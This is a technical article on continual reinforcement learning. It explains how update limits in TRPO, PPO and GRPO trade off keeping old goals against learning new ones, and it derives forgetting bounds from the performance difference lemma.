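# Retaining old goals while learning new ones: limited policy updates in sequential reinforcement learning

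## Sequential tasks, policies and how forgetting is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Usually there is one goal. In continual reinforcement learning, goals arrive one after another, and the agent has to learn each new one while keeping the skills it learned for the old ones. Neural networks tend to forget old skills because training on a new goal overwrites parameters that served the old ones. Performance on the old goals then drops, sometimes to nothing. Some methods reduce this forgetting by limiting how far each round of training can change the agent's behaviour, but this can also slow the learning of the new goal.

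Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem "catastrophic interference" in 1989. They had taught a small network the addition facts for one and then the facts for two, and a single round of practice on the twos spoiled its answers on the ones. Most authors now call it "catastrophic forgetting". The phrase "stability-plasticity dilemma" goes back to Stephen Grossberg, who built models of the brain around 1980 and asked how a brain can keep learning without losing what it already knows. Stability is how well performance on old tasks survives, and plasticity is how quickly and how well the agent learns a new one.

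### States, actions, policies and returns

For a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse, the *state* is its situation at one moment, such as its position and whether it holds a parcel. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as turning left at a junction. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here 1 when a parcel lands on the right shelf and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. At the junction, the robot might turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Training changes these probabilities, which a neural network computes in modern systems.

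The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps away adds 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, to the return. J(π) is the average return of policy π, and the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest J.

The *advantage* of an action is how much more return it brings than the policy gets on average from the same state. Suppose a left turn at the junction leads to a delivery five steps later, worth 0.59, and a right turn leads to a delivery ten steps later, worth 0.35. The policy above averages 0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.54. Turning left therefore has an advantage of 0.05 and turning right has an advantage of −0.19, so training makes left turns more likely.

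The *visitation distribution* gives the share of time a policy spends in each state, again with later steps counting for less:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s) ]

The bracket counts discounted visits to state s, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one across states. A robot that turns left four times in five rarely visits the right-hand aisle, but with another goal it may spend all its time there. Any average over visited states weights the states differently when the visits change, which causes much of the trouble with update limits.

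A *task*, or goal, is a reward function together with its environment. The agent trains on each task for a period before moving to the next. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual benchmarks, in which the states and actions stay fixed while the rewards and often the environment's dynamics change.

### Learning the new goal within an allowed loss

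With J_old for the return on the old goal and J_new for the return on the new one, the problem is to

maximise J_new(π) subject to J_old(π) ≥ J_old(π_old) − δ

Here π_old is the agent's policy before it started on the new goal, and δ is the largest drop in the old goal's return that the designer will tolerate. If the old return was 0.90 and δ is 0.05, every policy that still collects at least 0.85 on the old goal is admissible, and the best of these is the one with the highest return on the new goal. *CRL-VLA* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) had earlier used a similar form for image classifiers, with one constraint for every earlier task and a tolerance of zero. Because each constraint is an inequality, old tasks may still improve.

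Others put the old goals into the objective. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, subtract from the new return λ times the total fall in return on all earlier tasks. A constraint permits losses up to δ and rules out larger ones, whereas a penalty counts every loss but permits any loss if the gain on the new task is large enough. The two methods also use different baselines. Zeng and colleagues compare with the policy just before the current task, so return on old tasks can fall by up to δ again at each step of a long sequence. Luo and colleagues compare each old task with the policy at the end of that task's own training.

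An agent cannot solve either form directly. In the setting of Zeng and colleagues, the agent interacts only with the current task, so it cannot measure J_old by running a candidate policy on the old goal. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) uses the same kind of tolerance, which it calls ε, and notes that researchers typically approximate such problems by keeping parameters near their old values or replaying stored experience. Limiting the change in the policy is another approximation. It replaces the old return, which the agent cannot observe during training, with the distance between two policies, which it can compute.

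### A two-action example

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has one state and two actions, A and B, and ends after a single step. The old goal gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the new goal reverses these rewards. After training on the old goal, the policy chooses A with probability 0.99.

Suppose first that the agent cannot tell which goal is active. Its policy is then a single number, the probability p of choosing A, with J_old = p and J_new = 1 − p. The two returns always sum to 1, so any gain on the new goal is an equal loss on the old. With δ = 0.10, p can fall only to 0.89, which leaves a new return of 0.11. Reaching 0.90 on the new goal would take a δ of 0.89, which means giving up the old goal almost entirely. The penalty version does no better here. For λ below 1 the best policy always picks B, for λ above 1 it always picks A, and at exactly 1 every policy is equally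 good. *Primal Dual Continual Learning*, a 2023 paper on supervised learning, has a related general result that ties the feasibility of the constrained problem to whether the tolerances match the similarity of the tasks.

If the observation includes the goal, the agent sees "old" or "new" before it acts. The policy then has one number to set for each of the two states. A policy that picks A on "old" and B on "new" earns 1 on both goals, so the goals no longer conflict.

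*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes forgetting from what it calls interference, meaning tasks that no single policy can satisfy together. "Conflict" is a clearer term, since "catastrophic interference" is the older name for forgetting. In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits. The first task was to read the top-left digit and the second was to read the bottom-right one. A network with a single output layer lost almost all its ability to do the first task, even when trained with established methods against forgetting. Giving each task its own output layer was a simple remedy. The robotics benchmark *Continual World*, by Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, does this by design, and they acknowledge that the agent could not infer the task from its observations alone. Scores on such a benchmark therefore measure forgetting that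 a better training method could have avoided.

Telling the policy which goal to pursue guarantees only that a policy good at both goals exists. A lookup table would keep its entry for "old" unchanged while it learned "new". A neural network uses shared parameters to compute both answers, so an update meant for "new" can also change the answer for "old".

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two measures of distance recur. For action probabilities p and q in one state, the *total variation* distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

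TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler) is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence from p to q is the average, over actions drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under p to its probability under q. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions are the same, and its value depends on the order of comparison. Suppose the policy in the two-action example moves from choosing A 99% of the time to an even split. The total variation is 0.49. The KL from the old policy to the new one is 0.637 nats. In the other direction it is 1.614 nats, which is larger because the new policy often takes B, while the old one gave B a probability of only 1%.

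Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds the total variation in terms of the KL divergence. For the move just described, the bound is 0.56 and the actual TV is 0.49. In this example, the old return falls by exactly the TV, so a small KL guarantees a small loss. Luo and colleagues use the same inequality in their bound on forgetting.

A policy has one such divergence for every state, so a limit also has to average over states, and the choice of states matters. The current-task KL averages over the states of the task being trained, and the old-task KL averages over the states of an earlier task. When the agent cannot see the goal, there is only one state and the two averages are equal. When the observation names the goal, they can be very different. A policy that learns to pick B 99% of the time on "new", while its answer on "old" stays the same, has a current-task KL of 4.5 nats and an old-task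 KL of zero. A tight limit on the current-task KL would have blocked that harmless change. Luo and colleagues make this criticism of GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, whose KL term is computed only on current-task data. Every update limit thus involves a reference policy, a set of states and a measure of distance, and two methods that are both described as having a "KL constraint" may differ in all three.

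### Scores for a sequence of tasks

To record what a sequence of tasks does to an agent, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test it on every task after each stage of training. Write R(k, i) for the score on task i after training on task k, and b(i) for the score of the untrained network. An invented run of three tasks, scored by success rate, might look like this:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
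|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet, b(i) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| task 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| task 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| task 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Four summary measures follow from it, with K for the number of tasks:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Final average performance | mean of R(K, i) over all tasks | (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.67 |
| Backward transfer | mean of R(K, i) − R(i, i) over all but the last task | (−0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.20 |
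| Forgetting | mean of the best past score on i minus R(K, i), over all but the last task | (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Forward transfer | mean of R(i−1, i) − b(i) over all but the first task | (0.15 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.175 |

Backward transfer and forgetting differ because training on task 2 happened to raise the task 1 score from 0.80 to 0.90 before it fell. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed measuring forgetting from the peak score so that such a rise and fall would show. Wołczyk and colleagues instead measure from the score at the end of a task's own training and include the last task in the average, although it cannot have been forgotten yet. Their definition gives 0.13 for the same table. Comparing forgetting scores across papers therefore tells us little unless we check the formula each one uses.

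Each of these numbers can be misleading on its own. An agent that stopped learning after task 1 would score 0.80, 0.20 and 0.15 in every later row, giving zero forgetting but a final average of only 0.38.

Forward transfer in the table has a further weakness: it takes the score on a task *before* any training on it, so it cannot detect that an update limit made the training slow. Wołczyk and colleagues use a different quantity under the same name. They take the area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over the training period, and compare it with the area for an agent that learns the task alone:

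FT = (AUC − AUC_alone) / (1 − AUC_alone)

If the lone agent averages 0.50 and the sequential agent averages 0.40 because of its update limit, forward transfer is −0.20. Pan and colleagues warn against conflating the two versions of forward transfer. The learning-curve version is the relevant one for questions about update limits. Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure of the final level reached, which they call intransigence. It is the score of a reference model with access to all the data, minus the sequential learner's score on the new task immediately after training on it.

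### Slow because of the limit, or slow because of the network

A poor learning curve on a new task may mean that the update limit is holding back a network that could otherwise learn, or that the network itself has deteriorated, a condition known as *loss of plasticity*. The curve alone does not show which. *AltNet* (2025) gives a usable criterion for loss of plasticity: further training cannot improve the network's performance as effectively as it would improve a freshly initialised network's.

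In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. They used PPO, which discourages large changes in action probabilities at each update. Standard PPO performed well until the first change and then kept getting worse. PPO largely kept its ability to adapt when they added a penalty on large weights and continually re-initialised a few little-used units. Since these additions left PPO's update limit in place, the limit cannot by itself explain the decline. The ant's average performance also collapsed when friction was held constant, after rising for about 3 million steps.

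Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), changing the activation function mitigated the loss of plasticity but did not resolve catastrophic interference.

One way to test a network directly is to leave out reward and policy updates. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) took checkpoints of PPO agents during training and gave each a fixed budget to imitate the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Later checkpoints did this less well. PPO's limit on policy updates did not prevent the decline, and it became ineffective once the network's internal features had degenerated.

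A third cause of slow learning is too little exploration. The policy in the two-action example tries B once in a hundred attempts, so even an agent with a healthy network and no limit on its updates would get little evidence that B is now rewarded. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the continuous counterpart, PPO policies that add random noise of spread σ to each action. As σ shrinks towards zero, gradients grow and the loss surface sharpens, both of which other researchers have proposed as causes of lost plasticity. Grieco and colleagues regard the collapse of σ as one of the main contributors, while acknowledging that the field has no consensus on causes. If a PPO agent starts a new task slowly with σ already small, any of the three causes could be responsible. Telling them apart takes more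 than the learning curve: the task has to be rerun with the limit loosened, and again with the spread restored.

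## How reinforcement learning limits the size of one policy update

Algorithms such as PPO train in rounds. The agent runs its current policy, records the states, actions and rewards, and estimates the advantage of each action it took. It then adjusts the policy, discards the data and starts the next round. Each round's data come from the old policy, so they are reliable for evaluating a new policy only if the two behave alike.

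Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the gain from changing policy:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_old(s, a) ], with s from d_new and a from π_new

The states here come from the new policy's visitation distribution, and the agent has no data from it yet. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use a substitute, the *surrogate objective*, which keeps the old policy's states and corrects only for the change in action probabilities:

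estimated gain = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A_old(s, a) ], with s from d_old and a from π_old

The fraction is the *probability ratio*. If the new policy takes an action twice as often, that action's advantage counts double. At the old policy, the estimated and true gains have the same slope, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. The slope doesn't show how small the step has to be.

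The estimate can be far from the true return. Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction where turning left always earns 0.5, and turning right leads to an aisle where action X earns 1 and action Y earns 0. The old policy turns right 10% of the time and picks X in the aisle 90% of the time, so its return without discounting is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. An update then makes the robot always turn right and, because little of the data came from the aisle, always pick Y there. Turning right has an advantage of 0.36. Picking Y has an advantage of −0.9, but the estimate subtracts only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for it because the old policy reached the aisle 10% of the time. The estimated return is 0.54 + 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.81, but the true return is 0.

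Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that the gap between the true gradient and the one PPO computes from reused data is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved since the data were collected, so keeping updates small keeps this error small. The proof assumes bounded rewards and log-probabilities whose gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

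### Mixing in a better policy

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, takes a candidate policy π′ that looks better than the current policy π and mixes the two:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) · π(a|s) + α · π′(a|s)

At every step, the agent follows the candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. If the candidate is the disastrous policy above, the robot's return is 0.54 + 0.27α − 0.81α². The linear term is the change that the surrogate predicts. The quadratic term is the loss from reaching the aisle more often while choosing worse there. Any α between 0 and 1/3 improves on the old policy, α = 1/6 gives the highest return, and the full step α = 1 reduces the return to zero.

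In each round, the algorithm obtains a candidate policy that favours actions with large advantages and estimates its average advantage 𝔸 over the states that the current policy visits. If 𝔸 is too small, training stops. Otherwise, the algorithm mixes the candidate into the current policy with a weight of about (1 − γ)𝔸/4R, where R is the largest possible reward and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and R. This weight guarantees an improvement but makes each update very small. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the weight is 0.00025, so the candidate chooses about one action in 4,000. The method also assumes that the agent can restart from states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a physical robot. Because each update adds another candidate to the mixture, a long run would have to store many networks. Schulman and colleagues found such mixtures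 unwieldy and looked for a limit that works for any policy.

### Limiting the average KL divergence

Their algorithm, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), maximises the estimated gain subject to

E[ KL( π_old(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s) ) ] ≤ δ, with s from d_old

Schulman and colleagues limited the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation between the policies is then at most about 0.07. In theory, the method should penalize the largest KL in any state, but the theoretical coefficient makes the steps very small, and a separate constraint for every state is impractical. They therefore used the average as a heuristic replacement. They could test the maximum version only on a small pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly.

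A limit on the average KL divergence still allows large changes in a few states. A policy could make the earlier move from 99% to an even split, a divergence of 0.637 nats, in states that make up 1.5% of its visits and stay within δ = 0.01 if it changed nothing elsewhere.

To compute the step, let θ be the network's parameters, Δ the change in them and g the gradient of the estimated gain. For small Δ,

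ln π_{θ+Δ}(a|s) ≈ ln π_θ(a|s) + Δᵀ∇ln π_θ(a|s) + ½ Δᵀ∇²ln π_θ(a|s) Δ

KL(π_θ ‖ π_{θ+Δ}) is minus the average of the last two terms over actions drawn from π_θ. The average of ∇ln π_θ is the sum of π_θ · (∇π_θ/π_θ), which is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always one, so the linear term vanishes. By the same argument, the average of −∇²ln π_θ equals the average of ∇ln π_θ times its own transpose. This leaves

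KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[ ∇ln π_θ(a|s) ∇ln π_θ(a|s)ᵀ ]

F is the *Fisher matrix*, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters change the action probabilities. (It also appears in methods that protect old tasks by penalising changes to parameters.) The problem is now to maximise gᵀΔ subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ. At the optimum, g is a multiple of FΔ, so Δ points along F⁻¹g. Spending the whole allowance δ fixes the length:

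Δ = √( 2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g) ) · F⁻¹g

Compared with an ordinary gradient step, this takes shorter steps in directions where the policy responds strongly and longer ones where it responds weakly.

The two-action policy of the previous section, which picks A 99% of the time when the reward moves to B, illustrates the formula. If the policy has one parameter θ and picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), then F = 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and with δ = 0.01 the step has length √(0.02/0.0099) = 1.42. This step raises B's probability from 1% to 4.0%. Its exact KL is 0.017, well over the limit of 0.01, because the quadratic approximation is poor when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The largest step that satisfies the limit raises B's probability to 3.1%.

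TRPO therefore tries the full step, computes the actual surrogate and the actual average KL on the batch, and shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the KL is within δ. Schulman and colleagues found that without this line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy. F has one row and one column per parameter, so TRPO avoids forming it and uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors. Ten iterations on a tenth of the data were enough. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) still uses a maximum KL of 0.01 and ten iterations to train an underwater pipeline-tracking robot.

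The constraint on the update matters as well as its direction. The older *natural gradient* method also moves along F⁻¹g but multiplies it by a fixed step size. In the 2015 experiments, it did well on two easier tasks but failed to find a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, while TRPO solved all of these tasks.

### Clipping the probability ratio

PPO replaces the matrix calculations with a change to the objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write r for the probability ratio of a recorded action and maximise

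E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

where clip forces r into the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, usually 0.8 to 1.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, after which the term is constant and its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes once r falls below 0.8. The minimum keeps the gradient alive when r has moved the wrong way, so that training can undo the mistake. The agent makes several passes over each batch with an ordinary gradient optimiser, and the updated policy then becomes the reference for the next batch.

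Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The same algorithm with no limit averaged −0.39 because it ended far worse than a random policy on one task.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the interval, but it does not prevent the ratio from leaving. The two-action policy is an extreme case, with an advantage of +0.99 for B and −0.01 for A. The B samples stop contributing to the gradient once B's probability passes 1.2%. The A samples continue to push A's probability down until it reaches 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79, when B's probability is 21% and its ratio is 21. An optimiser that fully maximised the clipped objective would end up there or beyond. In practice, learning may slow sharply at 1.2%, because the push from the A samples is only a hundredth of the original. *BandPO*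 (2026) identifies this slowdown in language-model training, where rare but good actions barely gain probability because a fixed ratio bound limits each increase in proportion to the old value.

In a neural network the same thing happens across states, because an update for one sample changes parameters shared with the others. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) showed in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that a ratio already outside the interval moves further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points that way. In their experiments, this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Momentum, the optimiser's tendency to continue in its recent direction, can add to the effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals one at the start of each round, so the first step is the same as with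 an unclipped objective and only the learning rate limits its size.

Measurements confirm that ratios can leave the clipping interval. Wang and colleagues found over 30% of ratios outside the interval on three of their tasks, and maximum ratios above 4 on all of them. Engstrom and colleagues found that maximum ratios consistently broke the bound on a simulated humanoid, though the mean KL stayed within the range they allowed for TRPO. PPO therefore kept the policy close to the old one on average, even though the probabilities of some actions changed a lot.

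Limiting the ratio for the recorded action also does not bound the KL. With three or more actions, the recorded action's probability can stay fixed while another's falls to zero, which makes KL(π_old ‖ π_new) infinite. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that a ratio limit on every action in every state would bound the KL. For ε = 0.2, the KL would be at most −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 nats and the total variation at most 0.1.

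Findings differ on how much clipping contributes. Engstrom and colleagues removed it, retuned the other settings, and got a score slightly above PPO's on the humanoid task (831 against 806) and somewhat below it on two other tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed clipping or loosened ε to 0.6, training failed on every task. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. The unclipped agents that Engstrom and colleagues tuned used policy learning rates five to eight times smaller than their PPO agents did, which may have limited the size of each update without clipping.

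It is also unclear how well clipping restrains the policy after a change of goal. In *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on successive levels of a video game. After the switch, the policy made larger updates than a baseline did, and it stayed far from its reference throughout. This result comes from one game, but an old goal most needs protection when the goal changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues propose reshaping the limit into a Gaussian. Wang and colleagues had instead added a penalty that starts once a state's KL exceeds a threshold, so that the gradient can pull the policy back. Their version reached higher final rewards than PPO on the hopping (3,264 against 2,849) and walking (4,085 against 3,276) tasks.

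### Putting a price on divergence

The 2017 paper also tested a simpler idea, subtracting β times the average KL from the estimated gain. This penalty sets no fixed maximum on the KL. In the quadratic approximation the best step is F⁻¹g/β, and its KL is gᵀF⁻¹g/2β², so doubling all the advantages quadruples the KL of the update, whereas TRPO's step would not change. A fixed β therefore limits updates less on a task with large rewards than on one with small rewards, which is a drawback when tasks come in sequence. The adaptive version adjusts β after each update, halving it if the KL was less than two-thirds of a target and doubling it if the KL was more than one and a half times the target. Both versions scored below clipping, with 0.74 for the best adaptive setting and 0.72 for the best fixed one.

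GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a mathematical language model, uses both clipping and a KL penalty. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the rewards. GRPO then maximises the clipped objective minus β · KL(π_new ‖ π_ref).

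The clipped ratio compares the new model with the version that generated the answers shortly before. The KL term compares the new model with π_ref, a separate and usually older copy, such as the model before reinforcement learning began. Some implementations freeze this copy, while others update it periodically.

GRPO also computes the KL divergence in the opposite order from TRPO. If the reference model uses two solution methods equally often and training eliminates one, the divergence is ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) in GRPO's order and infinite in TRPO's. GRPO's penalty for completely abandoning an old behaviour is therefore modest and finite, so a large enough reward will outweigh it.

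### Reference policy, states and distance

The table compares the algorithms on these three choices and adds what happens when the policy reaches the limit.

| Algorithm | Reference policy | States | Distance | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | policy before the update | every state | mixing weight α, so total variation is at most α | cannot exceed it |
| TRPO | policy before the update | average over current-task states | KL(old ‖ new) | line search rejects the step |
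| PPO, clipped | policy that collected the batch | current-task states in the batch | ratio for each recorded action | incentive disappears |
| PPO, KL penalty | policy that collected the batch | average over current-task states | KL(old ‖ new) | cost rises with distance |
| GRPO, clipped term | model that wrote the answers | text of answers to current prompts | ratio for each token | incentive disappears |
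| GRPO, KL term | separate, older copy | text of answers to current prompts | KL(new ‖ reference) | cost rises with distance |

Every algorithm in the table except conservative policy iteration measures distance on the current task's states. In TRPO this affects the direction of the step as well as its size. Suppose the observation includes the goal, and the network is now training on "new". F is then an average over "new" states only. A parameter that barely changes the answers on "new" has a small entry in F, so the formula can allow a long step along it, even if it strongly affects the answers on "old". The line search would accept this step because it also computes the KL on the current batch.

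Mixing avoids this because it combines the policies' action probabilities without changing the old network's parameters. If the candidate picked B under both labels, an update with α = 0.1 would lower the old goal's return only from 0.99 to 0.89. But the next update would start from 0.89 and could lower the return by another 10%, to about 0.80.

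## How much one limited update can cost the old goal

An update limit protects the old goal only if a small change in the policy cannot greatly reduce the old return. An exact formula from Kakade and Langford, now usually called the *performance difference lemma*, relates the change in policy to the change in return. It holds for any two policies, regardless of how training turned one into the other, so it still applies when the agent changed its policy while pursuing a different goal.

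Throughout, J is the return on the old task, π_old and π_new are the policies before and after the update, and d_old and d_new are their visitation distributions on the old task.

### The performance difference lemma

Write V_old(s) for the return that π_old expects from state s onwards. The advantage of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, minus the value of the present one:

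A_old(s, a) = E[ r + γ · V_old(s′) ] − V_old(s)

Now run π_new on the old task and add up these quantities along the way, weighting step t by γ^t. Each step adds the discounted value of the next state, and the following step subtracts the same amount. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state remain:

Σ γ^t · [ r_t + γ · V_old(s_{t+1}) − V_old(s_t) ] = Σ γ^t · r_t − V_old(s_0)

Average both sides over many runs. The right side becomes J(π_new) − J(π_old), because both policies start from the same states. The left side becomes the average advantage of the new policy's actions, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) because the visitation shares add up to one. This proves the lemma:

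J(π_new) − J(π_old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_old(s, a) ], with s from d_new and a from π_new

Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, derives the same result by separating out one step at a time and leaves the version for tasks with a fixed number of steps as an exercise.

The warehouse robot from the previous section provides a check. Its new policy turns right, with an advantage of 0.36, and then picks Y, with an advantage of −0.9. Without discounting, the advantages add up to −0.54, matching the robot's loss of 0.54.

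### A bound on forgetting

The old policy's advantages average to zero in every state. The new policy's average advantage in a state, f(s), therefore comes entirely from the changes in its action probabilities:

f(s) = Σ [ π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s) ] · A_old(s, a)

Let M be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state of the old task. Then |f(s)| is at most 2M times the total variation between the two policies in that state. It is also at most M, because f(s) is an average of advantages.

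The lemma averages f over the states that the *new* policy visits, but a typical limit averages the KL over the states that the *old* policy visits. To connect them, split the average:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = 1/(1 − γ) · ( E[ f(s) ] + Σ [ d_new(s) − d_old(s) ] · f(s) ), with s in the first average from d_old

The average over d_old is the *action term*, the effect of choosing different actions in states the old policy already visits. The sum is the *visitation term*, the effect of reaching different states.

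Let k be the old-task KL. The average total variation is at most √(k/2), by Pinsker's inequality and because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average. The action term is therefore at most 2M√(k/2) = MD, where D = √(2k).

For the visitation term, we need to know how far apart d_new and d_old can be. Every visitation distribution satisfies

d = (1 − γ) · μ + γ · P d

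where μ is the distribution of starting states and P moves the agent one step under its policy. Subtracting the equation for π_old from the one for π_new gives

d_new − d_old = γ · P_new (d_new − d_old) + γ · (P_new − P_old) d_old

Let x be the sum of the absolute differences between d_new and d_old. Moving one step forward can't increase x, and two policies that differ by TV in a state produce next-state distributions whose absolute differences sum to at most 2TV. So x ≤ γx + 2γ · E[TV], which rearranges to

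x ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[TV] ≤ γD/(1 − γ)

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved this inequality, which they believed to be new. Since |f| is at most M, the visitation term is at most γMD/(1 − γ). Adding the action term gives MD/(1 − γ), and the factor in front of the lemma completes the bound:

|J(π_new) − J(π_old)| ≤ M · D / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a worse choice can recur at every step. The other is there because a single changed action can send the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where it may stay for the rest of the run. The bound applies to any pair of policies, so π_new can result from one update or a whole period of training, as long as k measures the distance between the starting policy and π_new.

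### What the bound assumes

Both policies have to run in the same old task, with the same dynamics, rewards and starting states. If the robot's wheels wear down while it learns the new goal, its old return can fall even though its policy, and therefore the KL, has not changed at all. The course notes *Approximate Planning* distinguish three versions of the lemma for this reason: two policies in one environment, one policy in two environments, and two policies in two environments. The proof above covers only the version with one environment. (The new task can have any dynamics it likes, since the bound never refers to it.)

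The advantages also have to be bounded, and the bound M has to hold for every state and action that either policy might reach. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, so a single disastrous action can have an advantage close to −100.

The bound averages the KL over states that the old policy visits *on the old task*. Most algorithms in the previous section's table compute their KL on the current task instead, so the bound doesn't apply to them without a further argument connecting the two KLs.

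Finally, k and M are exact quantities, but a training run has only estimates from a batch. A state missing from the batch adds nothing to the estimated KL, however much the policy has changed there. Kakade and Langford's algorithm allows for estimation error by estimating the candidate's average advantage to within a tolerance and subtracting that tolerance before choosing the step. The published bounds below make no such allowance, and Schulman and colleagues explicitly assume exact advantages when they prove that their theoretical algorithm never makes the policy worse.

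### Four published bounds

Schulman and colleagues bounded the error of the surrogate objective rather than the change in return. The true return is at least the surrogate's estimate minus

4γM/(1 − γ)² · k_max

where k_max is the largest KL in any state. This penalty shrinks in proportion to the KL, whereas the bound above shrinks only with its square root. Their proof explains why. Imagine running both policies with the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action in most steps. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first time they disagree, and errors come only from a second disagreement after that. If disagreements are rare, two in one run are much rarer.

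Achiam and colleagues replaced the worst state with an average, which is what TRPO limits in practice. Their penalty is

γε/(1 − γ)² · √(2k)

where ε is the largest |f(s)| in any state and k is the KL averaged over the old policy's visits. This is the visitation term of the derivation above, with ε in place of M. Their theorem also allows other functions of the state in place of V_old. The new policy's own value function would make the penalty vanish and the formula exact, but it is too expensive to compute for every candidate policy.

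From this they derived a worst-case guarantee for TRPO that one update with limit δ can lower the return by at most γε√(2δ)/(1 − γ)². The proof uses the fact that the agent could have kept its old policy, with an estimated gain of zero, so the update it chose must have an estimated gain of at least zero. That reasoning holds only for the task the agent is training on. An update that maximises the estimated gain on the new goal can have a large negative estimated gain on the old one, so the bound for the old goal must include the action term again.

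Their algorithm can limit this term by treating other quantities as costs, such as the time a robot spends outside a safe area, and requiring the estimated cost to stay below a set level. The true cost can then exceed that level by at most γε√(2δ)/(1 − γ)², with ε now computed from the cost. An old goal could be one of these costs, but the agent would need data from the old task to estimate it. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes an update that ignores the cost. The worst case then includes an additional ε/(1 − γ), which doesn't disappear when γ = 0.

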